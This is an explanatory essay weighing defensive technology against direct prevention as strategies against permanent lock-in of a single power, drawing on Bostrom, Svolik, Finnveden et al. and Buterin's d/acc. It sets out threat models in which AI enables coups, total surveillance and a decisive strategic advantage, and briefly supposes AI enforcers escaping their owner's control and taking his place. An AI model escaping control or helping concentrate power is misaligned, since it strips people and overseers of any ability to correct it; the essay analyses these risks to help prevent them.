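# Defensive technology or direct prevention: two strategies against the permanent rule of a single power

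## What is permanent lock-in of a single power, and what are the two strategies against it?

Permanent lock-in of a single power is a hypothetical future in which one state, company, small group or AI system holds so much power that nothing left in the world can ever remove it. No ruler has ever achieved this. Past dictators depended on soldiers, officials and heirs, and sooner or later some of these people failed them or turned on them. Lock-in is a concern largely because advanced artificial intelligence could take over the work of all these people.

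There are two broad strategies for preventing permanent lock-in. One is to develop *defensive technology*, which helps people resist attack or coercion more than it helps them carry it out, so that people, communities and states stay hard to subdue and power stays distributed. The other is *direct prevention*, which tries to stop the takeover itself through rules, audits, access limits, treaties, hardware controls and deterrence. Governments and researchers can pursue both, but the strategies sometimes conflict. An encrypted network that protects dissidents from the police can also hide a secret weapons programme from inspectors, and anyone who wanted to rule the world would want to control an inspectorate powerful enough to find every such programme.

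### When a single power becomes permanent

The idea of a single power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls it a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The category is wider than world government. It includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and that people hardly notice in daily life. Bostrom thinks that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that a good one would have advantages, such as ending arms races.

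A single power is not always a tyranny, and its rule is not always permanent. A world republic would have one supreme authority, but its citizens could vote out the government and rewrite its laws. Both strategies are meant to prevent a single power from ruling permanently with nobody else able to control it.

Very large empires have not been permanent either. The Mongols at their height ruled about 20% of the world's land and 30% of its people, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The British Empire reached about a quarter of both, and in the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist governments. Most of this rule has ended, and all of it was reversible because the rulers had no means of stopping rivals, subjects and their own successors from undoing it.

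A government might use AI and surveillance to make itself impossible to remove at home while other great powers carried on as before. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously and suggests that capturing one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such a regime would oppress a large part of humanity with no foreseeable end. Strictly speaking, though, this is lock-in only if the rest of the world has also lost the ability to change it. A regime with perfect control at home still has to trade with other states, keep up with their weapons and worry about what its people hear from abroad.

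### How dictatorships have ended

Past dictatorships show what a permanent one would have to overcome. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied how authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008. He looked only at exits outside the constitution, so he left out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary handovers. Of the remaining 316 leaders, he could clearly establish what had happened to 303. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303, or more than two thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

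Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one. He argues that the number is high because a dictator rarely controls enough resources to rule alone. He needs generals, party bosses and policemen, and these allies can turn on him. Their threat to do so is the only effective check on him, because no independent court will enforce his deals with them. If he gets away with enough small seizures of power at their expense, the threat stops being credible and he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all reached that point, and none of them was removed by his inner circle. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army brought down Saddam and an uprising brought down Qaddafi. So a few rulers have eliminated the most common way of losing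 power without any help from AI, but their rule still ended in other ways.

The success of a popular revolt also depends partly on whether the ruler's own forces keep obeying him. When protests spread across Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse the crowds. After a time the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest.

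Svolik's figures concern leaders, but a regime often survives its leader's fall. Brezhnev's coup replaced the Soviet leader, and the Communist Party stayed in power for another quarter of a century. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, base their data on this distinction and cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, as the Shah's Iran did in 1979. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy. Counting fallen dictators therefore greatly overstates the evidence that tyranny cannot last. But even the replacement of one autocracy by another is evidence against lock-in, because it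 shows that somebody could still overthrow the government.

The ruler's death seems to be the one threat to a dictatorship that no dictator can prevent. In the extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" that Econlib (2005) published, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession is the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity. A new leader may not believe in the system as the old one did, and the Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over.

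The figures on deaths in office seem to be evidence against his view. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 cases of dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary of their study, the regime lasted through the following year in 87% of cases. The researchers also reported on Good Authority, a political science site, that coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a dictator died, compared with 32% when autocrats left in other ways. They conclude that a dictator's death in office rarely creates an opportunity for change.

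But a 13% failure rate, though small for one handover, adds up over many. If every ruler's death carried that risk independently, a regime would have about a 50% chance of surviving five deaths and a 6% chance of surviving twenty. If each ruler served for 25 years, a thousand-year regime would go through forty rulers, and its chance of surviving all their deaths would be about 0.4%. This is a rough calculation from the short-term figure, and it leaves out the slower change of beliefs that Caplan has in mind. Still, it shows how succession can be a minor problem for a dictatorship over a decade but a severe obstacle to permanent rule.

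Defeat in war accounts for few of Svolik's cases, but it ended several of the worst regimes of the twentieth century, including Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Other countries can also limit the damage from a bad regime without fighting it. Bostrom lists several ways this happens: competitors overtake the country, its people emigrate, new technology gradually reaches it, and more successful societies give reformers a model. Caplan sees a dilemma in this for totalitarian governments. They can shield their future leaders from foreign ideas and fall behind their rivals, or they can keep up and expose those leaders to influences that weaken their faith in the system. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no foreign rivals.

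### How advanced AI could close the exits

All of these exits depend on people whom the ruler either needs or cannot reach. The argument that AI makes lock-in possible is that it could let the ruler do without the first group and reach the second.

Coups and mutinies account for most of the removals. A ruler who commands autonomous weapons needs fewer soldiers, and one who can hand administration, policing and intelligence work to AI systems needs fewer allies. A general can't refuse to fire on a crowd, or send his tanks to the palace instead, if the weapons operate without him. Replacing people with AI could also help someone take power, which researchers call an AI-enabled coup. The replacement works only if the systems obey the ruler and nobody else. Engineers who maintain them, or officials who hold the access codes, could become a new inner circle with as much opportunity to betray the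 ruler as the old one.

Revolt requires people to find one another and organise before the police find them. Cameras, phone records and lie detection, with AI to sift the results, could expose a movement when it was still only a few conversations, and automated propaganda could keep most people from joining. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology could also make it easier for resisters to share information. Lock-in depends on whether surveillance can become so complete that no group large enough to threaten the regime can form.

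AI could also remove the need for a human successor, who might reform the regime as Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. A ruler could instruct an AI system to pursue his goals after his death and give it control of the army, the surveillance network and the computer systems that defend both. Software does not age, and engineers can copy it to new machines when the old ones wear out. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that a computer can detect and repair damage, can keep each copy identical to the original.

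AI could remove the last way out of a single power's rule, which is the existence of other independent states. A state far enough ahead in AI might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to overcome all others. It could conquer its rivals or threaten them until they handed over control of their critical systems. After that, it would only need to watch for anyone catching up and strike before they did. With no independent state left, the checks on Bostrom's list would disappear together, since there would be nowhere to emigrate to and no freer country to copy.

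A ruler has to close all of these at once, and history suggests that doing so is the hard part. AI police don't protect a ruler from a stronger neighbour. A ruler who conquers the world with a human army still has generals who may want to replace him, and an immortal AI administrator is of little use to a government that loses a war.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that permanent lock-in is feasible. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the intellectual work humans do. The paper argues in three steps. Digital storage can preserve a detailed specification of someone's values without losing any of it. With enough investment, people could build institutions out of AGI systems that would faithfully pursue those values until something outside stopped them. If most of the world's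 economic and military power stood behind such an institution and equipped it to defend itself, it could last for millions of years or longer.

The argument therefore assumes that AGI will arrive and that engineers will learn how to make it pursue a given goal reliably, which is an open problem in AI research. Most importantly, the third step assumes that the institution already has most of the power behind it. The argument is about what someone could do with that position, and it includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to reach it. If the assumption about reliable goals failed and AI enforcers escaped their owner's control, the owner would lose his permanent rule, but the enforcers might take his place.

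Sceptics doubt that anything human could last so long. The opening post of the online discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* points out that rulers' plans for their dynasties usually fail within a few generations, through bad marriages and ordinary genetic variation, and asks how any system of oppression could survive more than a hundred. One reply is that a world government might use genetic engineering to make its subjects docile. A simpler reply, which follows from the work of Finnveden and his co-authors, is that the objection applies to dynasties, not to an AI system that carried out a dead ruler's wishes. Some people who take lock-in seriously also have doubts. The blog Cold Takes used the idea to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but its later post *Weak point in "most important century"* conceded that this treatment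 of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. The argument relied in part on informal notes by Riedel. The later report by Riedel and his co-authors fills much of that gap on technical feasibility. Whether rivals and subjects would let anyone get that far is a political question, and the evidence on it is still mostly analogy with past regimes.

### How likely it is

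The published estimates are for *stable totalitarianism*. Totalitarianism is autocracy that enforces the population's complete subservience to the state, and 80,000 Hours calls it stable if it lasts for many millennia or forever. Lock-in of a single power is a broader category, because a single power could also rule permanently without mass terror.

80,000 Hours estimates the chance of permanent entrenchment over the next hundred years or so at about 0.3%. It multiplies three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. 80,000 Hours says it is very unsure of all three numbers, and small changes in opinion change the result a lot. Someone who kept the second guess but thought the technology was certain to arrive and an attempt had a 50% chance of success would get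 12.5%. The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate already assumes that somebody will do the work the two strategies propose.

Caplan gives a higher figure, a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Much of the gap comes from the longer period, since a 0.3% risk in each of ten centuries would add up to about 3%. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. At least 4.9 of his five percentage points therefore come from futures with fewer countries than today. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, his estimate drops to 3% if parents are free to choose and rises to 10% under extensive government regulation.

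None of these numbers is a measurement, since nothing of the kind has ever happened, but Caplan's still matter for policy. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2008), he warns that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for something worse. According to the summary of his reasoning in an earlier edition of the 80,000 Hours profile, fascism and communism both grew as movements convinced that the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could avert, and fear of climate change or engineered pandemics might likewise push states into unions built on surveillance. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is a serious risk, but holds that international institutions with strong enforcement powers may be necessary anyway, and says it does not know how to weigh that need against the risk.

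### The two strategies

Defensive technology tries to preserve ways out of a single power's rule, or to prevent anyone from becoming strong enough to remove them. Encrypted messaging is a simple example. The sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so a government that taps the network cannot read it. To read an opposition group's messages, the government has to break into phones one by one, which takes far more work than reading everybody's mail at a central exchange. Bostrom remarked in 2005 that wider use of cryptography might make it harder to form a singleton that relied on strong central control. The best-known programme of this type is d/acc, the technologist Vitalik Buterin's plan to speed up technologies that protect people relative to those that threaten them.

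Engineers can write defensive software and citizens can install it without the agreement of a would-be ruler or anyone else, at least where the law allows. But protection depends on wide adoption and on keeping pace with attackers, and the same tools can also protect a government from other states. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses good cybersecurity to defeat an international effort to stop dangerous AI development on its territory.

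Direct prevention targets the people who might attempt a takeover and the means they would need. 80,000 Hours describes a proposal for shared international institutions that would monitor where developers are building advanced AI and what they intend to do with it. The institutions could also use remote shutdown technology to stop a dictator who obtained a dangerous system from using it. In terms of the three guesses above, the technology would still exist, but it would be out of an aspiring ruler's reach, and the risk of discovery might discourage him from trying. Defensive technology acts mainly on the last guess, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

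Direct prevention requires cooperation from the actors who have the most to lose by it. Leading AI companies have to admit auditors, and powerful states have to accept limits on themselves as well as on their enemies. Someone also has to do the monitoring and have the power to intervene, so Caplan's warning applies here too.

| | Defensive technology | Direct prevention |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | How hard people, communities and states are to attack or coerce | The takeover itself: who gets the means, who can find out, what it would cost to try |
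| Who must cooperate | Developers, funders and enough users; not the would-be ruler | AI companies, chip makers and governments, including the strongest |
| What failure looks like | Attackers outpace the defences, or a tyranny adopts them for its own protection | Someone evades or abandons the rules, or the enforcer becomes the single power |

Some measures belong to both strategies. For example, a government might require an AI company to give several parties access to its most capable model, such as the legislature, the courts and the executive, or a group of allied states, so that no one of them can use it to overpower the others. This rule is direct prevention because it controls access, but it also achieves the aim of defensive technology by giving each party the means to protect itself. Limits on autonomous weapons can also combine the two strategies. A law might forbid any single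 person to command a large robotic force, and engineers might build the control system so that it accepts no order without several independent approvals. The design would constrain even a commander who ignored the law, unless the commander could replace the engineers.

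## How is defensive technology supposed to keep power distributed?

In theory, defensive technology makes permanent rule less likely by removing people's need for a protector. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that decentralised, democratic and liberal politics thrive when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

The argument is that making defence easier makes conquest and coercion harder, so small states and communities can survive beside large ones. Their people can protect themselves and don't have to obey somebody in return for safety. That leaves no protector who could turn the role into permanent rule.

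### What each step assumes

The cost of conquest depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The security dilemma is that a state which arms for its own safety frightens its neighbours, who arm in turn and leave everyone less safe. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack it. The answer depends largely on geography and technology. He also asked whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone if defence is cheaper than attack and its weapons are recognisably defensive. But if attack is cheaper and the same weapons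 serve both purposes, even a state that wants peace has reason to strike first.

Buterin's argument therefore assumes that engineers can shift this balance on purpose, and that they can recognise a defensive technology before they build it.

Small states are harder to protect, because a rich attacker can afford the extra cost of attacking. A military rule of thumb says that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Suppose that one state has a fifth of the world's wealth, fifty equal states share the rest, and all spend the same share of their wealth on their forces. Each small state has 1.6% of the world's wealth, so the large one outspends it by 12.5 to 1. A three-to-one advantage for defence won't save it, and the attacker grows richer with every conquest. But if the fifty states pool their forces, they outspend the attacker by four to one and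 can hold out even if defence has no advantage. Small defenders therefore survive only if defence is enormously cheaper than attack or if they help one another. Armies have seldom had so large a defensive advantage, but encryption may, since a phone can encrypt a message in an instant and a government could spend a fortune without breaking the code.

People can do without a protector only if they can obtain and run their own defences. Buterin wants defence like that of Switzerland, and "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles worked well as defences, but only a lord could afford one. His castle protected him from the king and gave him power over the villagers who sheltered behind its walls. Today a school can buy an air filter to protect its pupils from airborne disease, but only a rich state or an alliance can run a network of radars and missile interceptors, so the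 people who rely on that network still depend on a protector.

Finally, the argument assumes that would-be rulers rise mainly by offering protection, but some rise in other ways. A general or a chief executive might seize power from inside an institution he already helps to run, and a company that everybody depends on might come to dominate without attacking anyone. Widespread defences might make the resulting rule harder to enforce, but they would not prevent either rise to power.

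### From active shields to d/acc

The idea of defending against dangerous technology with more technology is much older than Buterin's programme. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Some might escape and multiply like a plague. Governments might also use them to replace workers, and Drexler feared that totalitarian states would then have no reason to keep their people alive.

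Drexler didn't think a worldwide ban could work. Biochemistry leads to assemblers in small steps, so negotiators would find no natural place to draw the line, and inspectors could not search the world for microscopic machines and software. Only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could hold the technology back indefinitely, and Drexler called this "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". He proposed instead the *active shield*, an automated defence that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers would develop it by testing threats and defences against each other in tiny sealed laboratories.

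Drexler thought such shields were possible because living things have defended themselves against molecular invaders for a billion years, and because a defender fights on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiled resources. But he admitted that the means of attack would come first, because a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system to stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system.

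To get through this period, he relied on what he called the leading force, the government or group of governments that first built assemblers. He hoped the democracies would be first. He expected the leading force to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage and probably to use it to stop opponents from catching up. The shields would then only have to stop weapons that people could build in secret. He thought a stable balance of power "too much to hope for", because a lag of a single day might be fatal. So the original plan for active shields depended on something very close to a decisive strategic advantage. Drexler knew that this meant a greater concentration of power than any in history, and he proposed to control it with open institutions and strong checks and balances. If these failed, the shields would not protect the world from the leading force itself.

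Drexler also sketched a less partisan design, a space-based system that would fire only at massive flights of missiles and could not tell one side's missiles from the other's. No general would command it from day to day. He wrote that it would protect both sides, as a sea or a mountain range did in earlier wars. In Jervis's terms, such a defence would look different from an offensive weapon, as long as each side could check that nobody had altered the machinery. Drexler suggested that rival states inspect its key designs and components.

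The computer scientist Bill Joy objected in 2000 that a shield against runaway replicators looked too dangerous for him to imagine anyone deploying it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, replies that attempts to block research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defence. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't answer his objection to deployment. A shield that can find and destroy any replicator on Earth could probably destroy many other things.

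The Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* proposes dividing the shield into many parts that monitor one another as well as the public. If one part went rogue, the rest would together need enough force to stop it. The design is meant to keep a few people from killing everybody with cheap weapons, without relying on a world government strong enough to stop them, which the worst people would try to control and which would be a single point of failure. Even so, the design needs sensors almost everywhere, because dangerous biology and nanotechnology operate at a molecular scale, and the institute itself says that people should be aghast at so much surveillance. The parts must also stay independent, since one attacker might capture all those that ran the same software or bought from the same supplier.

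The general principle behind such plans, which Bostrom stated in 2002, is that people should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Writers now call this *differential technology development*. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg and three colleagues developed it into a guide for research funders. They distinguished technologies that make a risky invention safer, technologies that protect people from its effects, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk. The benefit in all three cases depends on the order in which technologies arrive. A vaccine platform is far more useful if it exists before an engineered virus than if it comes a year later.

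This principle doesn't settle who should control the protective technology, so a world government could follow it. Buterin's version is a strategy against lock-in because it also addresses who has control. He first set it out in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had called for faster technological progress in general. Buterin (2023) shared much of his enthusiasm but thought that the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit would not be enough to steer it in the right direction.

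Buterin's fear of lock-in starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot had limited attention and had to rule through local agents, so his subjects always had somewhere to hide. Buterin observed that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He worried that the same kind of management technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country and leave opponents nowhere to hide.

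He wanted to speed up defence in four fields. Physical defence includes resilient infrastructure, such as equipment that lets people live without long supply chains. Biological defence includes air filtering, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that local laboratories can make. Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as the theft of money from a digital wallet. Information defence covers cases where they disagree, such as disputes over misinformation.

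In 2025 Buterin defended all three parts of the name, decentralised, defensive and accelerating, by considering what happens if one is dropped. If people spread powerful technology widely but neglect defence, they may avoid the dictator they feared, but attack stays easy. This leaves them exposed to catastrophe, or to someone who takes power by offering protection and then keeps it permanently.

People who want defence but don't mind central control run a different risk, which is that the central authority may itself cause the danger. Buterin gives two examples from Covid. The World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne, and research funded by several governments may have created it. Scientists still dispute the second example, but his argument depends only on the general point that authorities make large mistakes and that nobody can correct an authority that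 has no rivals.

The last group wants decentralised defence but would slow technology down. Buterin replies that delay is very harmful, and that unless a totalitarian authority enforces the slowdown, whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. This is his weakest argument. He concedes that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, and denies only that such efforts can work forever. In an emergency, he would himself support a temporary cut in the world's computing power. Cheating can also undermine d/acc, since someone can work on attack while everyone else works on defence. Accelerating technology helps only where the extra speed benefits defenders more than attackers.

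By 2026 Buterin also had a more modest-sounding goal. Bankless (2026), a cryptocurrency publication, reported his call for "sanctuary technologies" that would create "digital islands of stability in a chaotic era". Such islands could survive in a world where attack was generally easy. They would keep some people free to communicate and trade, but would not stop anyone from conquering the land those people lived on.

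### Mountains, islands and open plains

Buterin's evidence that easy defence encourages freedom is mostly geographical. He attributes part of Switzerland's survival to its mountains, and describes the country as so decentralised that many locals can't name the president. Mountains also protected the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia. The anthropologist James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that communities there spent centuries avoiding the states in the valleys. The sea protects island states in a similar way, and Buterin thinks people flourish most where trade is easy and invasion is difficult. His example of land that is hard to defend is the Eurasian steppe, where armies could ride for weeks without meeting an obstacle.

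These free societies all had good natural defences, but to show that the defences helped, one also has to look at the many well-defended places that were not free. Like Switzerland, Tyrol and Savoy are Alpine, but princely dynasties ruled both for centuries. Albania is mountainous, and Enver Hoxha added tens of thousands of concrete bunkers while running one of the harshest dictatorships in Europe. The sea protected Japan during more than two centuries of Tokugawa rule, and the shoguns used this security to keep foreign ideas out. By contrast, Denmark is flat but has been a democracy for most of the last hundred years.

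The favourable cases are also less clear than they look. Several cantons of the old Swiss confederation ruled territories whose people had no say in their government, and the mountains did not stop a French army from overthrowing the confederation in 1798. The steppe frontier also sheltered runaway serfs from Russia and Poland, who joined Cossack communities that elected their own leaders.

Zomia may be the most instructive case, because Scott explained both how the refuge worked and how it ended. The terrain protected the hill peoples, but they also lived in scattered settlements, moved often and grew crops that tax collectors found hard to seize. Scott said that his account largely ceased to apply after the Second World War, when roads, telephones and aircraft brought the hills within reach of the valley governments. This history supports Buterin's belief that politics is shaped by how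 hard it is to coerce people. It also shows that a natural defence lasts only until somebody invents a way around it, so a strategy against permanent rule has to keep renewing its defences.

Statistical studies of terrain avoid relying on hand-picked examples. In a 2012 paper, the economists Nathan Nunn and Diego Puga compared countries by the ruggedness of their land. Rugged land is hard to farm and cross, and in most of the world it goes with lower incomes. In Africa they found that it goes with higher incomes, and they traced the difference to the slave trades, when rugged land helped people escape raiders. The finding is good evidence for the first step of the argument. Terrain made coercion harder, so fewer people fell victim to it, and the benefit was still visible generations later.

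*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, found, however, that mountainous countries had a higher risk of civil war after 1945. The hills that hide people from slave raiders and tax collectors also hide guerrilla armies. A government that can't control its territory isn't necessarily liberal, and its citizens may turn to a local warlord for protection.

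Neither study tested whether rugged terrain leads to freer government. A direct test would have to separate terrain from other factors that tend to accompany it. Small island states are often democracies, for example, but many are also former British colonies with tiny populations, and either fact might explain their politics just as well as the sea does. The geographical record reasonably supports the claim that defence helps people resist coercion, but offers much less support for the claim that they will govern themselves freely afterwards.

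### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Political scientists have tested the offence-defence balance mainly as an explanation of war, and several think it fails. Keir Lieber, in *War and the Engineers* (2005), examined railways, the new rifles and artillery of the nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons. The usual rule is that inventions which improve movement favour attack and inventions which improve firepower favour defence. Lieber found that, except for nuclear weapons, these innovations did not shift the results of battles as the rule predicts, and that beliefs about the balance did little to explain why leaders chose war. For example, the French and their allies had at least as many tanks as the Germans in 1940 but used them differently, so the tank alone does not explain the German victory often credited to it.

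In "Offense-Defense Theory: An Empirical Assessment" (2005), Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney tested statistically whether wars and lesser military disputes were more common in periods when attack had the advantage. They found little support for the theory, but the result also raises doubts about the measures, because a single score for a whole period treats the balance between Britain and Germany, which are separated by sea, as the same as the balance between two neighbours on a plain.

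Defenders of the theory reply that such scores measure the wrong thing. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the balance exists between particular pairs of states, and that analysts should estimate it as a ratio of costs, assuming both sides fight as well as they can. Military planners routinely make such estimates. Karen Ruth Adams also found more support for the theory in "Attack and Conquer?" (2003), a study of the great powers from 1800 to 1997. She reported that attack and conquest were more frequent when offence had the advantage.

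This supports Buterin's argument more than the failed predictions of war weaken it. States go to war out of fear, ambition and miscalculation, and many wars change few borders. A strategy against lock-in can succeed despite wars as long as nobody wins everything, so evidence about conquest bears on it most closely. However, Adams studied only great powers, and the argument also depends on the small units surviving.

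Lieber's objection is more serious for people who fund d/acc than for historians, because funders have to judge an invention before anyone has used it. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) considers calling a technology defensive if it saves lives and offensive if its owner can use it to kill people in another country. By that definition a vaccine could count as offensive, since a group can cause deaths by withholding it, yet nobody would call a vaccine a weapon. He adds that many nuclear states have described their arsenals as defensive. Buterin accepts that some technologies will be both offensive and defensive, and that their role may change over time. He compares defence to freedom, an idea that people find useful even though they dispute its boundaries.

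The comparison works for clear cases. An air filter is very hard to use as a weapon, so funders can support it without a theory of war. The comparison works less well for a tool that finds flaws in software, because defenders can use it to repair the flaws and attackers can use it to break in. Whether such a tool helps defenders more than attackers depends on who gets it first and how quickly defenders install their repairs.

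### Who pays for defence

The market may not produce enough of a technology even when everyone agrees that it is defensive. Economists call something a *public good* if people benefit from it whether or not they have paid, as with clean air in public buildings or free security software. Nielsen points out that safety and security are often public goods, and that markets have tended to undersupply them. He thinks the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He regards the question of how to make safety profitable as a major gap in Buterin's plan.

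The gap is wider for d/acc than for other safety programmes because it is committed to decentralisation. A company usually earns money by controlling something customers need, while d/acc tries to minimise central points of control. Buterin acknowledges that this makes many traditional business models harder to use. He also observes that the leading projects in most of his chosen fields, including vaccines, are proprietary.

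One of his answers is quadratic funding, a way of dividing a pool of money among projects according to how many people support them. The formula adds up the square roots of the individual donations and squares the result:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the donations to one project. If a hundred people give a dollar each, the project receives (100 × 1)² = $10,000. If one person gives $100, it receives (√100)² = $100, which is no more than the donation itself. The pool pays the difference between the award and the donations, and organisers scale the awards down if the pool is too small. A project that helps many people a little can therefore receive more than one with a single rich patron, without a central committee having to choose between them.

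Buterin says that in practice quadratic funding has become a popularity contest. Projects that people see every day attract donations, while the obscure programs those projects depend on do not. He noticed a deeper problem for defensive technology while advising Gitcoin Grants, which used quadratic funding to support projects around the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Donors could reward a project but had no way to register that it did harm, so a fully neutral system would fund both sides of a war. He proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated the idea. Somebody still has to decide that the money should go to defence, because quadratic funding can only show what a crowd wants.

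Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful. In one version, a small group of experts judges the results, which reduces the influence of popularity but increases that of personal connections. In Buterin's latest scheme, deep funding, jurors compare two projects and judge which contributed more to a third, and by how much, rather than estimating what a project is worth to humanity. Anyone can submit an AI model that predicts these judgments across a whole network of projects, and the scheme gives most weight to the models that agree best with the jurors. He justifies the smaller questions with a well-known study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The method might direct money to neglected programs, but somebody still has to supply it.

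So far, much of that supply has come from philanthropy and luck. Balvi, a fund that supports open-source work on airborne disease, began in 2021 with a windfall of Shiba Inu coin, a cryptocurrency. Investors have also shown some interest. 80,000 Hours, in the introduction to its interview with Buterin, described a programme at the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First that paid founders' living expenses for twelve weeks while they looked for ideas in defensive technology, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Such investment can work for a product that a hospital or a bank will buy, but it is less suitable for a vaccine design that anyone may copy, which is the kind of defence d/acc's supporters most want.

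Buterin also suggests making the owners or operators of equipment legally liable for some of the damage if an AI system hacks into it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. They would then have to pay for better security or risk ruin, and nobody would have to decide centrally which security products to subsidise. Courts and a government would have to enforce the rule, so even this decentralised programme would depend on the state to get its defences funded.

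## Does defence keep up with attack?

Defence keeps up with attack well in some fields and badly in others. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that as both sides invest more, the balance often favours attackers at first and defenders later.

### Why more spending can help attackers first

A wall along a border is the simplest example. Half a wall is worth little because an invader can walk round the end, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army came through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

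They apply the same reasoning to software. A *zero day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the program's makers and users do not. Suppose that a program has N flaws, that attacker and defender search for them independently, and that each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, the expected number of zero days is:

zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

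The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything he finds. More effort on both sides helps him until each puts in five units. Beyond that, it stops helping him because the defender has already fixed most of the flaws.

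A great power can outspend nearly everyone, so assuming equal effort favours the defender. Suppose instead that the attacker spends ten times as much as the defender. If the defender spends five units, the attacker finds all ten flaws and can use the five that the defender missed. But if the defender spends ten, the attacker has no flaws left to use, however much it spends. A small army can't achieve this against a much larger one. Small defenders of software can also pool their work very easily, because one repair to a popular program protects everybody who installs it.

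The model leaves out a lot, including the new flaws that programmers keep adding and the delay before users install repairs. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that the defender benefits if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws. They expect defence to win decisively in the long run if its tools can find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this depends on organisations paying for defence, because even a small attack succeeds against a target that makes no effort to defend itself.

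Spending will eventually favour defence only if full protection at any one point stops an attack there and the defender can afford full protection everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions but think defence against drone swarms might.

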